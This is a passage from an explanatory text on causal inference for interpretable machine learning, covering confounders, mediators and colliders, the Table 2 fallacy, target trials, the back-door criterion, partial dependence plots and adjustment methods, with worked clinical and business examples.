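A feature may carry weight because it stands in for another. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated an outcome that depends directly on three features. One of these, X₅, is the square of another feature, X₃, plus a little noise. They fitted one additive model with X₅ and another with X₃ in its place. The typical prediction errors were 0.528 and 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

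An analyst can check whether a feature is standing in for another by removing it and refitting the model. If accuracy hardly changes and the weight shifts to another feature, the two are interchangeable for prediction, but this does not establish which one affects the outcome. In the simulation, X₃ does affect the outcome, partly through X₅, but the prediction errors would be the same if X₃ were a by-product with the same statistical relationships to all the other variables.

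Reverse causation is common with medical tests. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts which cancer patients will develop a dangerous blood clot. An automatic procedure reduced 20 candidate features to two: the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after the clotting system has become active. D-dimer is therefore a sign of clotting, not a cause, so we would not expect a drug that only removed it from the blood to prevent clots. Checking that the test came before the diagnosis does not rule out reverse causation, because a clot can begin to form well before a doctor diagnoses it.

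Recording habits matter when an entry depends on whether someone chose to ask, test or write something down. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model, for example, partly reflects when staff chose to measure it. *Does Smoking Protect against Being Hospitalized for COVID-19?* (Berlin and Thomas, 2020) criticizes a study that found surprisingly few smokers among hospital patients. Hospitals often record smoking badly, and none of the papers the study relied on had checked smoking status with a biochemical test. If staff tend to leave the question blank for the sickest patients and the database treats a blank as "non-smoker", smoking will look protective. Comparing the entries with an independent measurement, such as a nicotine test, would reveal such errors.

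### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe the participants in Table 1 and list the adjusted estimates for every variable in Table 2. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading all the estimates in Table 2 as the same kind of effect.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. They assume that age affects smoking, HIV and stroke, that smoking affects HIV and stroke, and that HIV affects stroke. The researchers fit

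log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

Age and smoking confound the effect of HIV on stroke, so including them is correct, and β₁ is the total effect of HIV. But HIV mediates the effect of smoking, and the model holds HIV fixed, so β₂ leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. Similarly, β₃ leaves out any effect of age that goes through smoking or HIV. To get the total effect of smoking, the researchers would have to drop HIV and keep age. To get the total effect of age, they would have to drop both HIV and smoking. No single regression of this kind can therefore give all three total effects.

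A study can also get its main estimate right while the two printed below it are wrong. Suppose an unmeasured variable U, perhaps some aspect of upbringing, affects both smoking and stroke. β₁ is still correct, since U is connected to HIV only through smoking, which is in the model. But U confounds β₂, and β₃ is also biased, because smoking is a collider of age and U, and holding smoking fixed creates an association between them.

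*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* (Green and Popham, 2019) shows with real data how much this can matter. The data cover 1,248 people aged 35 in the west of Scotland, 5.9 percent of whom reported poor health. The table gives odds ratios, where 2 means the odds of poor health are twice as high. The last column is based on the assumptions that education affects occupation, that both affect income, and that there are no other confounders.

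| | All three in one model | Total effect, adjusting only for earlier causes |
|---|---|---|
| Low education | 1.44 | 2.43 |
| Manual occupation | 1.99 | 2.33 |
| Low income | 1.68 | 1.68 |

Education appears to matter least in the single model and most in the last column. The ranking is uncertain because these estimates are imprecise (the 95 percent interval for the 2.43 runs from 1.32 to 4.47). It also depends on the assumed causal order. If income affected occupation and education instead, the total effect would be 2.48 for income and 1.44 for education. Green and Popham consider that order less plausible, but the regressions alone cannot exclude it.

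The same mistake is easy to make with a transparent model, because a list of coefficients or a page of shape functions presents all the features in the same format. They are comparable as parts of the prediction, but one curve may be close to a total effect, another may be a direct effect, and a third may come from a confounder.

### Smoking and COVID-19

In a well-known case from the first months of the pandemic, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, linked the medical records of 17,278,392 adults in England to 10,926 deaths from COVID-19. Their model included age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, smoking, obesity and many diseases. Current smokers had a hazard ratio of 0.89, meaning their rate of death from COVID-19 was 11 percent lower than that of otherwise similar people who had never smoked. The researchers then tried other sets of variables.

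| Variables held fixed | Hazard ratio for current smoking (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 (0.90–1.06) |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 (0.98–1.18) |

Smoking causes chronic respiratory disease, which is therefore a mediator. Holding it fixed removes one of the main ways smoking could make COVID-19 more deadly. This could bring the ratio down towards 1 but would not by itself make smoking look protective. *Lost without a cause* (Van Cauwenberg, De Paepe and Poppe, 2023) adds that respiratory disease is probably also a collider, since air pollution or genes may cause it and also affect the risk of dying from COVID-19. A smoker with lung disease may well have got it from smoking, but a non-smoker must have got it some other way, and that other cause may be particularly dangerous in combination with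 the virus. Smokers can therefore look comparatively safe among people with lung disease.

A variable that sharply changes a coefficient may be a confounder rather than a mediator. In the same study, high blood pressure had a hazard ratio of 1.09 with only age and sex held fixed, and 0.97 once diabetes and obesity were added. Obesity raises blood pressure, so it is plausibly a confounder, in which case adjusting for it was right.

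Williamson and colleagues warned readers not to interpret their estimates as causal effects, and specifically said that the smoking estimate was not one. In *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020) had objected that an earlier version mentioned "a slight protective effect" in current smokers, and that people on Twitter were already repeating that smoking was protective. They asked the team to decide whether the study was predictive or causal, and to improve or remove the table of estimates. In *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, the team defended descriptive analyses as a starting point from which it and others could develop prediction tools and causal studies. That defence is reasonable when little is known about a new disease, but it does not justify reading the 0.89 as the effect of smoking.

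The 1.07 is a better estimate of the total effect, but its interval includes 1, and smokers may differ from other people in ways the records don't cover. A Dutch study, *Risk of death due to COVID-19 among current and former smokers*, found that the risk was 8 percent higher for current smokers, which was not statistically significant, and 30 percent higher for former smokers. The timing of the records also matters, because people often give up smoking when they become ill, which leaves a healthier group of current smokers. *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19* therefore gives useful results based on smoking status five years earlier. People who smoked then had a higher risk of dying from COVID-19, but a lower risk of going to hospital or intensive care with it. A protective effect on death looks unlikely, but the lower risk of hospitalization still needs an explanation.

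### The subscription simulation

With real data, nobody can check these explanations against the true effects. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues therefore used their own equations to simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business. Their model had eight features: discount, advertising spending, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, other interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. They hid two variables from the model: the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs the customer encountered.

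In one study, researchers trained boosted trees to predict renewal and explained the predictions with SHAP. The three most important features were discounts, advertising and bug reports, and the model was misleading about the effects of all three.

| Feature | Apparent effect on renewal | True effect | Can adjustment repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Raises it | None | No, because need is unrecorded |
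| Discount | Lowers it | Raises it slightly | No, because need is unrecorded |
| Advertising | Raises it | None | Yes |
| Economy | Raises it | Raises it | No repair needed |
| Sales calls | Raises it too little | Raises it | Yes, by leaving out interactions |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs. They are also more likely to report those bugs and to renew. In the simulation, encountering a bug slightly lowers the chance of renewal, but need has a much stronger effect. The feature also reflects recording habits, since it counts only reported bugs.

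The discount term is a more realistic version of the −3 above. In the simulation's equations, raising a discount from zero to 50 percent adds only about 0.18 to the log-odds of renewal, while one extra unit of need directly adds 1.26. Customers with less need get larger discounts, so the effect of need, the omitted variable, easily outweighs the true effect of the discount.

Advertising has no effect on renewal, but the company advertises more to heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups renew more often. The model could have relied on its usage and upgrade features alone, but the fitting procedure favours simple models, and advertising combines information from both. Dillon and colleagues remark that nothing about this result looks wrong. A company would probably accept it and discover the mistake only after spending the money, so the analyst should also investigate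 terms that match everyone's expectations.

The model's description of the economy matched its causal effect because the simulation drew the economy's value at random, independently of every other feature and of the hidden variables. The economy therefore had no confounder, and no other feature shared its information. Dillon and colleagues could check from the data that the economy was unrelated to the other recorded features, but they knew it was independent of the hidden variables only because they had written the simulation. In a real company, someone who knew the business would have to judge whether, for example, regions with strong economies also had customers with more need for the product.

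Sales calls were random too, but part of their total effect passes through interactions, and the model divided that effect between the two features. When Dillon and colleagues fitted a model with sales calls alone, the result was much closer to the true total effect.

Double machine learning corrected the advertising estimate by comparing the parts of advertising and renewal that the other features did not predict. The p-value was 0.85, so if advertising had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 85 percent of the time. A high p-value does not prove that an effect is zero, but the simulation's equations show that this one is. The correction was possible because usage and upgrades, the only two confounders, were both in the data and did not fully determine advertising. The simulation set the advertising budget by multiplying usage by a random number between 0.90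 and 0.99. If the company had followed an exact formula, otherwise identical customers would all have received the same amount of advertising, and there would have been no differences to compare.

The same method failed for discounts. It still gave a large negative effect with all seven other features held fixed, because none of them measured need well enough. Dillon and colleagues conclude that the company would have to measure need or something closely related to it, or find or create randomness in who gets a discount.

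They also suggest that holding a feature fixed is generally safer when the analyst is unsure, because wrongly including a feature tends to hide or split an effect, whereas wrongly omitting one tends to create a false effect. This advice is questionable if the feature might be a collider. In the breakfast example, holding patients' glucose fixed created an association between breakfast and diabetes where there was none. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, call a variable a "bad control" if adding it moves a coefficient away from the effect.

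Boosted trees usually count as a black box, but the model in this simulation could have been made readable. Each tree was only two levels deep, and the sum of such trees can be rewritten exactly as an additive model with terms for single features and pairs of features. Drawing the whole model as curves and heat maps, like the pneumonia model, would have revealed the same misleading patterns, so the errors can't be blamed on opacity or on SHAP. Some readable models would avoid the advertising error, for instance a regression that represented usage and upgrades correctly and had no penalty favouring fewer features. No readable model could avoid the discount error without information about need.

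scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* demonstrates this with an ordinary linear regression. In simulated data on 10,000 workers, a college degree adds 2 to the hourly wage and each unit of ability adds 5, and people with more ability are more likely to get a degree. With ability in the model, the regression recovers the 2. Without it, the coefficient on the degree is too large. By the omitted-variable formula it should be about 3, since graduates have roughly 0.2 units more ability and 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3. The share of the variation in wages that the model predicts falls only from 97.5 to 96.8 percent.

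## Stating the causal question and its assumptions

An analyst who suspects that a feature affects the outcome still has to state the question precisely. "Do discounts matter for renewal?" leaves open which customers, how large a discount, and how soon they would have to renew. An estimand specifies a population, two interventions, an outcome and a time at which to measure it. For example, among customers whose contracts end next quarter, how many more would renew within 30 days if all of them got a 20 percent discount than if none did?

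The feature with the surprising weight is not always the thing to intervene on. In the pneumonia model that feature was asthma, but the doctor's decision was between home and hospital, so a useful estimand is

P(death within 30 days | do(treat at home)) − P(death within 30 days | do(treat in hospital))

for adults who arrive with pneumonia and a history of asthma. Asthma now defines the population, and the intervention is the place of treatment, which was not even a feature.

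### The target trial

A good way to find the gaps in a causal question is to write down the randomized experiment that would answer it. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, call this experiment the target trial and divide its protocol into seven parts. They illustrate it with the question of whether hormone therapy after menopause raises the risk of breast cancer, studied using a database of health-care claims.

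| Part of the protocol | The trial one would run | The nearest thing in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years | The same women, if their records go back at least two years |
| Treatment strategies | Start estrogen plus progestin and stay on it unless a listed illness occurs, or take no hormones | Women who started the therapy, and women who did not |
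| Assignment | By lot, and the women know which strategy they got | Adjustment for the confounders present at the start |
| Follow-up | From assignment until diagnosis, death, loss of contact or five years | The same, from the date on which a woman starts a strategy |
| Outcome | Breast cancer diagnosed by an oncologist | Diagnosis codes, after a check against medical records |
| Contrast | The effect of being assigned to a strategy, or of following it | A comparison of women who started with women who did not, or of those who kept to each strategy |
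| Analysis | A plan written in advance | The same plan, with more adjustment |

*Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* explains that the first six parts define the estimand and the seventh specifies how to estimate it. Filling in the second column often shows that the data can answer only a related question. For example, suppose the trial would exclude women whose mammogram showed calcifications, but the database records only that a mammogram took place. The analyst then has to decide whether a trial that included those women would still be of interest.

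A poorly chosen start of follow-up can cause avoidable bias. Some earlier studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who never had. But hormone therapy raised the risk of heart disease soon after women started it, so many of the most susceptible women had already left the group of current users by the time such a study began. Hernán and Robins think this may be one reason observational studies missed the early harm. Writing a trial protocol would have revealed the problem, because no trial can assign women to have already been taking hormones for years.

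*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, is a 21-item checklist for reporting the trial and its imitation side by side. They expect the approach to remove errors like the one about current users, but researchers must still deal with confounding, measurement error and missing data. Because the imitation lacks random assignment, its reliability is limited by how well researchers adjust for confounding.

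### Features that nobody can assign

Some features are hard to write a protocol for. People can lower their body mass index through exercise, diet or surgery, and these may have very different effects on how long they live, so do(BMI = 25) does not describe a single intervention. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats an intervention on body mass index as ill-defined until the researcher specifies it further, and it puts race in the same category.

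One remedy is to ask about something that a person could change. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the names on job applications so that some sounded white and others African-American. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes this as a well-defined question about the perception of race, unlike the vaguer question about race itself. But according to *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), the effect of the name equals an effect of perceived race only for applications where the name would change the reader's perception in the intended direction. The name must also influence the decision only through what the reader perceives about the applicant. Those perceptions may include things other than race, such as social class, so the experiment compares readers' overall impressions of the applicants rather than perceived race alone.

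Another remedy is to split the feature into parts. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes two proposals for race. Sen and Wasow treat it as a "bundle of sticks", while VanderWeele and Robinson ask about factors that are easier to change, such as education. Age can be split up in the same way. If the jump in the pneumonia model's age curve did reflect retirement, the exact question would be about the effect of retiring at 65 rather than 68, and a government can influence when people retire.

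Pearl rejects this distinction. He argues that researchers can apply do(x) to any variable, and that the effect of obesity on mortality is well defined even though diet and surgery may have different effects. This is a fair point about explanation, since the moon's pull causes the tides even though nobody can move the moon. But an effect of obesity that corresponds to neither diet nor surgery doesn't help someone decide which of the two to fund.

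Researchers who do want to guide action are often vague about the intervention too. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025), in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, cite a review of 146 epidemiological studies, 29 of which set out to estimate the effect of a hypothetical intervention. Only one of the 29 clearly described how the intervention would happen. Watson and colleagues don't think every study needs to describe an intervention. They defend a category of "realized" effects, meaning the effects that past conditions had on a particular group of people. This category suits exposures such as birth weight that nobody sets directly.

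### Drawing the graph

Their running example is whether low birth weight raises inflammation at age 21. They start the graph with an arrow from birth weight to inflammation, then add every plausible common cause, such as the mother's age, her education and the household's wealth. They choose these from theory, earlier studies and fieldwork rather than from correlations in the dataset, because a mediator or a collider can produce the same correlations as a confounder. They also add a node for unmeasured common causes, so that readers can see that the graph is incomplete. Finally, they consider adult body mass index, which many analysts would adjust for because it affects inflammation. Birth weight affects it too, so holding it fixed would remove part of the effect and could also introduce collider bias through factors such as childhood adversity.

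Each graph is for one feature and one outcome, so an analyst who wants the effects of five features has to work through the process five times.

The back-door criterion then decides whether a proposed adjustment set is good enough. A back-door path is any route along the arrows, in whichever direction they point, that leads from the feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow *into* the feature. An adjustment set passes if

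1. the feature does not affect any variable in the set, directly or indirectly, and
2. the set blocks every back-door path.

The set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider on that path. It also blocks a path that runs through a collider if it contains neither that collider nor anything the collider affects.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give a graph in which adjusting for an obvious confounder is not enough. Suppose, for example, that severity of illness affects both treatment and death. Patients from rural areas arrive with more severe illness, and their local hospitals offer different treatment. Frailty makes illness more severe and death more likely. The graph then has four back-door paths from treatment to death.

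| Back-door path | Nothing held fixed | Severity held fixed | Severity and rural home held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| treatment ← severity → death | open | blocked | blocked |
| treatment ← rural home → severity → death | open | blocked | blocked |
| treatment ← severity ← frailty → death | open | blocked | blocked |
| treatment ← rural home → severity ← frailty → death | blocked | **open** | blocked |

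Adjusting for severity closes the first three paths but opens the fourth, because severity is a collider on that path. Also adjusting for either rural home or frailty closes the fourth. The analyst can therefore use rural home and doesn't have to measure frailty, which hospitals seldom record well.

### Adjusting for severity in 1,000 patients

Now take a simpler case, with invented numbers, in which severity on arrival is the only confounder.

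| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

A decision tree that splits only on treatment has two leaves, which predict a 25 percent risk of death with treatment and 16 percent without. The tree is easy to read and both figures are correct for these patients, but it makes the treatment look harmful. Within each level of severity, treated patients died at a lower rate than untreated patients.

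The adjustment formula takes the death rate at each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is among all the patients:

P(death | do(treatment)) = P(death | treatment, severe) × P(severe) + P(death | treatment, mild) × P(mild)

This gives a death rate of 17.5 percent with treatment (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) and 25 percent without it (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5). Treating all 1,000 patients would therefore lead to 75 fewer deaths than treating none. The tree was misleading because 80 percent of its treated patients were severe cases, compared with 20 percent of the untreated.

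The answer also depends on the population in the estimand. Among the 500 patients whom doctors treated, 34 percent would have died without treatment (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10), so treatment lowered their risk by 9 points. For the 500 untreated patients, who were mostly mild cases, it would have lowered the risk by only 6 points, from 16 to 10 percent. A hospital needs the first figure if it is considering withdrawing the treatment and the second if it is considering extending it.

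The formula is correct only if the graph is correct. Suppose instead that the hospital had assigned the treatment at random, and that staff recorded severity a week later, after the treatment had made many cases worse. The table could contain the same numbers, but severity would then be a mediator and the unadjusted figures would be correct, so the treatment would raise the death rate from 16 to 25 percent. An analyst can't tell from the table alone whether the treatment prevents 75 deaths per 1,000 patients or causes 90.

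### Three more conditions

Even with the right adjustment set, the calculation needs three further conditions.

The intervention must be well defined, a requirement epidemiologists call consistency. If some of the 500 treated patients got a full course of a drug and others got a single dose, the 17.5 percent applies to that mixture, and the hospital cannot infer from it what would happen if everyone got the full course.

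One person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Contagious disease is the usual exception, because vaccinating one person protects others. Scarce resources can also violate this assumption. The death rates of 30 and 5 percent come from a hospital that was treating 500 patients. If the treatment needs an intensive-care bed, trying to treat all 1,000 might change those rates.

Finally, both options must occur in every group that the analysis compares, which is called positivity. If doctors had treated all 500 severe cases, no method of estimation could recover the 40 percent from these records. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) discusses ambulances that can diagnose and treat a stroke at the scene. These ambulances operate only within a certain radius, so there are probably no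 records of how patients outside it fare with one. Researchers can check the data for groups that lack one of the options, although they can't check for missing confounders that way. They can then restrict the analysis to groups in which both options occur, but as Watson and colleagues point out, this changes the estimand.

### Partial dependence plots

The adjustment formula may look familiar to people who interpret models. To draw a partial dependence plot for treatment, an analyst sets treatment to "yes" for every person in the dataset, leaves their other features alone, and averages the predictions, then does the same with "no". With n people, a model g and a treatment value t,

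partial dependence at t = (1/n) × [g(t, other features of person 1) + … + g(t, other features of person n)]

Suppose a larger tree splits on both treatment and severity, and so predicts the four death rates in the table. Setting all 1,000 patients to "treated" gives 500 predictions of 30 percent and 500 of 5 percent, which average 17.5 percent. Setting them all to "untreated" gives an average of 25 percent. These averages equal the adjusted figures because the calculation is the same. Zhao and Hastie call this a curious coincidence and conclude that a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect if all the other features in the model together satisfy the back-door criterion.

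They list three requirements for a successful causal reading. The model must predict well, so that it is close to the process that generated the outcomes. Someone must know enough about the subject to draw a causal graph and confirm that the back-door criterion holds. There must also be a suitable plot. The causal conclusion depends almost entirely on the second requirement, and interpretability software does not help meet it.

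A model can meet the second requirement for one feature and not for another. In the same four-leaf tree, the partial dependence for severity is 35 percent for severe cases and 7.5 percent for mild ones, a gap of 27.5 points. But severity affects who gets treated, so treatment is a mediator, and the plot holds it fixed. If a vaccine could turn every severe case into a mild one, and doctors went on treating mild cases as they do now, the death rate would be 9 percent, compared with 32 percent if every case were severe. This total effect of 23 points is smaller than the 27.5-point gap because severe cases usually get the treatment, which offsets some of the harm.

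Zhao and Hastie try the idea on public datasets. In one, which covers 506 areas around Boston, they ask how air pollution affects house prices. The plots are roughly flat until pollution is fairly high, and then prices drop. To read this causally, they assume that pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. They acknowledge that such assumptions are their own judgement. The first assumption is debatable because one of the features is the share of poorer residents, and dirty air may well influence who moves in. If so, the plot leaves out part of the effect. They also leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from confounding that the features do not capture.

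In the same data, houses farther from the city's employment centres cost more. But when Zhao and Hastie held the other features fixed and drew a separate curve for each area (an individual conditional expectation curve), houses very close to the centres were worth more. Both results can be right, because the first may be the total effect of distance, including the effects of things that come with a central location, such as crime, and the second may be the direct effect. A buyer choosing between two otherwise identical districts needs the direct effect.

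Zhao and Hastie's study of 39,797 news articles has a more convincing causal graph. Editors usually settle the headline near the end, so the other features plausibly come before it. Articles with emotionally extreme headlines got up to 30 percent more shares in the raw comparison, but the partial dependence plot showed an effect of no more than 10 percent. The first requirement can also fail. With data on 398 car models, three algorithms gave conflicting results on whether slower acceleration raises or lowers fuel economy when the other features are fixed. They recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses to study more carefully.

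If positivity fails, part of the plot depends on predictions for combinations of features that never occur, like the applicant with a savings account and no interest statement. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, notes that positivity is closely related to this extrapolation problem.

### Total and direct dependence

In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) propose a plot that lets the mediators change with the chosen feature. The user supplies a causal model of the features. For each person and each value of the chosen feature, the method sets the feature to that value, uses the causal model to work out how the other features would respond, and feeds the results to the predictive model. They call the average prediction at each value the total dependence. For severity in the four-leaf tree, it would give the 32 and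 9 percent above.

Their main example has three variables on arbitrary scales: parents' income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S. Apart from random noise,

F = 2P³ and S = F − P²

If P rises from 0.5 to 1, the direct part of the change in salary is −(1 − 0.25) = −0.75. But funding also rises from 0.25 to 2, which adds 1.75, so the total change is +1. An analyst who held funding fixed would conclude that richer parents lower their children's salaries. A random forest trained on these data had a different error. Its direct curve went up where the true one goes down, and a causal dependence plot would faithfully show that incorrect curve.

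Loftus and colleagues prove that a partial dependence plot is always identical to their plot of direct dependence, so it has a causal interpretation, though only for the model's output. They also use real measurements of signalling molecules in human cells to show how much the choice of plot can matter. The predicted level of one protein fell when they raised the level of another, called PKA, and held everything else fixed, but it rose when they let the change in PKA affect the other molecules.

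Drawing a total dependence plot requires a causal model of the chosen feature and everything it affects. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask what an analyst can conclude with much less. They take a yes-or-no feature and compute the average change in the prediction when the feature switches from "no" to "yes" and the others stay the same, which is the gap between the two points of its partial dependence plot. They prove that this number is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that

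- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities,
- no two effects cancel out exactly,
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and
- no relevant variable is missing from the data.

The third condition is often easy to check. A biologist may not know which genes regulate which, but knows that genes affect the amount of a protein they produce. The fourth is harder. Cheng and colleagues relax it by allowing a cause to be missing if a stand-in for it is recorded, and they count the method as successful when it picks out the stand-in. That is reasonable for judging whether a model has learned something sensible, but not for deciding what to change. In the lending example, picking out the savings account would count as a success, even though it only stood in for thrift.

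In simulations with 40 to 80 variables, the features with a nonzero effect matched the true direct causes 93 to 99 percent of the time when no causes were missing. With six causes missing and no stand-ins for them, the figure fell to about 70 percent. In another test, on simulated insurance claims, a logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6 percent accurate. The regression's six highest-ranked entries all belonged to true direct causes, but the forest's fourth and fifth entries belonged to accident severity, which affects the cost of the claim only indirectly.

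### Where the graph comes from

Most causal graphs are drawn by people who know the subject, so their mistakes carry over into the conclusions, and they may disagree. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give an example from dentistry. Poor cleaning leads to gum disease, but gum disease also changes the gums in ways that make teeth harder to clean, so one expert might draw the arrow from cleaning to disease and another might draw it from disease to cleaning. Repeated measurements can help settle such a dispute. Bashir and colleagues think disagreement matters less than hidden assumptions, since readers can at least argue with a graph they can see.

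Alternatively, a causal discovery algorithm can infer a graph from the data. The basic versions of the main families of algorithms all assume that causes do not run in loops, and each family needs further assumptions.

| Family, with an example | How it works | Further assumptions | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence tests (PC) | Removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once some others are held fixed | No hidden common causes, no effects that cancel exactly, reliable tests | The direction of many arrows |
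| Independence tests with hidden causes (FCI) | Does the same, but allows for unmeasured common causes | No effects that cancel exactly, reliable tests | Still more directions, and whether some links come from a hidden cause |
| Scores (GES) | Searches for the graph that fits best, with a penalty for extra arrows | No hidden common causes, no effects that cancel exactly, a suitable score | The same as PC |
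| Patterns in the noise (LiNGAM) | Looks for the direction in which the unexplained part of the effect is independent of the cause | No hidden common causes, straight-line effects, noise that does not follow a normal distribution | Nothing, if the assumptions hold |

The undecided arrows remain because different graphs can imply the same pattern of independence. In X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y, X and Y are related but become unrelated once Z is known. A collider, X → Z ← Y, produces the opposite pattern, so algorithms can often recognize colliders and use them to orient some arrows. LiNGAM can orient more arrows only because it assumes more about the equations.

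For the 1,000 patients, the first three families would be almost useless. Any two of treatment, severity and death are related, whether or not the third is held fixed, so an algorithm like PC would return three links without directions. Six graphs fit equally well, and only two remain once we use the fact that death came last. If severity affects treatment, the treatment saves 75 lives per 1,000 patients, but if treatment affects severity, the treatment causes 90 more deaths per 1,000. A nurse who remembers whether staff recorded severity before or after treatment could tell us which graph is right.

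Real data seldom come with a known graph, which makes these algorithms hard to test. Loftus and colleagues ran PC on a well-known set of breast-tumour records, and the result left open whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse. There is no known graph for checking the arrows that PC did orient. Biologists have supplied a graph for the signalling molecules in human cells, and researchers treat it as the truth, but Loftus and colleagues had to choose the direction of one arrow themselves to avoid a loop. An algorithm's score on that dataset would therefore depend partly on that choice.

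An analyst who can't decide between several graphs can run the analysis under each one. Loftus and colleagues do this for the salary example, where they draw a band between the curves from two graphs, one in which parents' income affects school funding and one in which it does not. If the band stays on one side of zero, the direction of the effect is the same with or without the arrow from parents' income to school funding. For the 1,000 patients, the band would run from −7.5 to +9 percentage points.

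## Estimating an effect when the confounders were measured

If the causal graph is right and the data contain every variable in the adjustment set, the remaining problem is estimation. For the 1,000 patients in the previous section, whose only confounder was severity of illness, four death rates and a weighted average were enough. Larger adjustment sets soon divide the data into groups too small for this method. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a hospital stay affects the medical spending of 656 American households. The eight control variables have 3,072 possible combinations, so most combinations contain no household. An analyst then has to use data from people who are similar but not identical, and the usual methods differ in how they do this.

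### Regression, matching and weighting

A linear regression of death on treatment and severity, fitted to the 1,000 patients, gives

predicted risk of death = 10.5% + 27.5 points × (1 if severe, otherwise 0) − 7.5 points × (1 if treated, otherwise 0)

The coefficient on treatment equals the adjusted difference between 17.5 and 25 percent, or 7.5 points. Regression uses every patient, gives a standard error, and stays readable with dozens of confounders. It combines information across patients by assuming a form for how the risk depends on treatment and the confounders. Here it assumes that treatment lowers the risk by the same amount for everyone, although the true reductions are 10 points for severe cases and 5 for mild ones.

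The assumption did no harm here only because of how doctors had assigned the treatment. If they had treated half of the severe cases and 10 percent of the mild ones, with the same four death rates, the adjustment formula would still give −7.5 points, but the regression would give −8.7. Regression gives the most weight to groups closest to an even split between treated and untreated, because those groups offer the best comparison, so its coefficient moves toward the 10-point effect among severe cases. Ahrens and colleagues warn more generally that estimates from convenient linear models may not even approximate a causal effect. One remedy is to let the effect of treatment vary with severity in the model and then average the predictions over all patients, as a partial dependence plot does.

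Matching compares each treated patient with an untreated patient who has the same confounders. If the analyst uses each patient only once, the table yields 100 severe pairs and 100 mild pairs. On average, 35 of the 200 treated patients and 50 of the 200 untreated patients in these pairs die, so the difference is again −7.5 points, but the analyst has left out 600 patients. If the analyst reuses untreated patients until all 500 treated patients have a match, 25 percent of the treated patients die, compared with 34 percent of their matches. This difference of −9 points is the effect on the patients whom doctors treated. The analyst therefore has to choose a matching rule that fits the estimand.

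Matching doesn't assume a shape for the relationship between the confounders and the outcome, and analysts can easily see when a patient has no counterpart. But exact matches become scarce as confounders are added, since 20 yes-or-no confounders allow more than a million kinds of patient. Analysts often match on the propensity score instead, which is the probability of treatment given the confounders (0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones). Comparing patients with the same score removes the measured confounding if the scores are correct. However, a young patient with severe illness and an old patient with mild illness may have the same score, which makes it harder to judge by eye whether the comparison is fair.

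Weighting keeps every patient and makes the rare kinds count for more. Each patient counts in inverse proportion to the probability of getting the treatment that he or she actually got. A treated severe patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a treated mild patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted number of deaths among treated patients is

120 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 175

out of a weighted total of 400 × 1.25 + 100 × 5 = 1,000, which is 17.5 percent. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 250 deaths out of 1,000. Weighting doesn't require a model of the outcome, but it is fragile when some of the probabilities are close to zero. A treated patient whose probability of treatment was 1 percent counts 100 times, but would count only 50 times if the analyst had estimated that probability at 2 percent.

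### Double machine learning

Machine learning is appealing for this adjustment because it can fit complicated relationships without anyone choosing their shape in advance, but the most straightforward way of using it gives biased results. Methods such as the lasso and random forests shrink or smooth the relationships they fit in order to predict new cases well. This is called regularization, and it leaves some of the confounding in place.

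Suppose a regularized model estimates the effect of severity as 23.5 points instead of 27.5. If the analyst subtracts 23.5 points from the outcome of every severe patient and then compares treated with untreated patients, the difference is −5.1 points instead of −7.5. Each severe patient's outcome is still 4 points too high, and 80 percent of treated patients are severe, compared with 20 percent of untreated patients, so the difference shifts by 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4 points.

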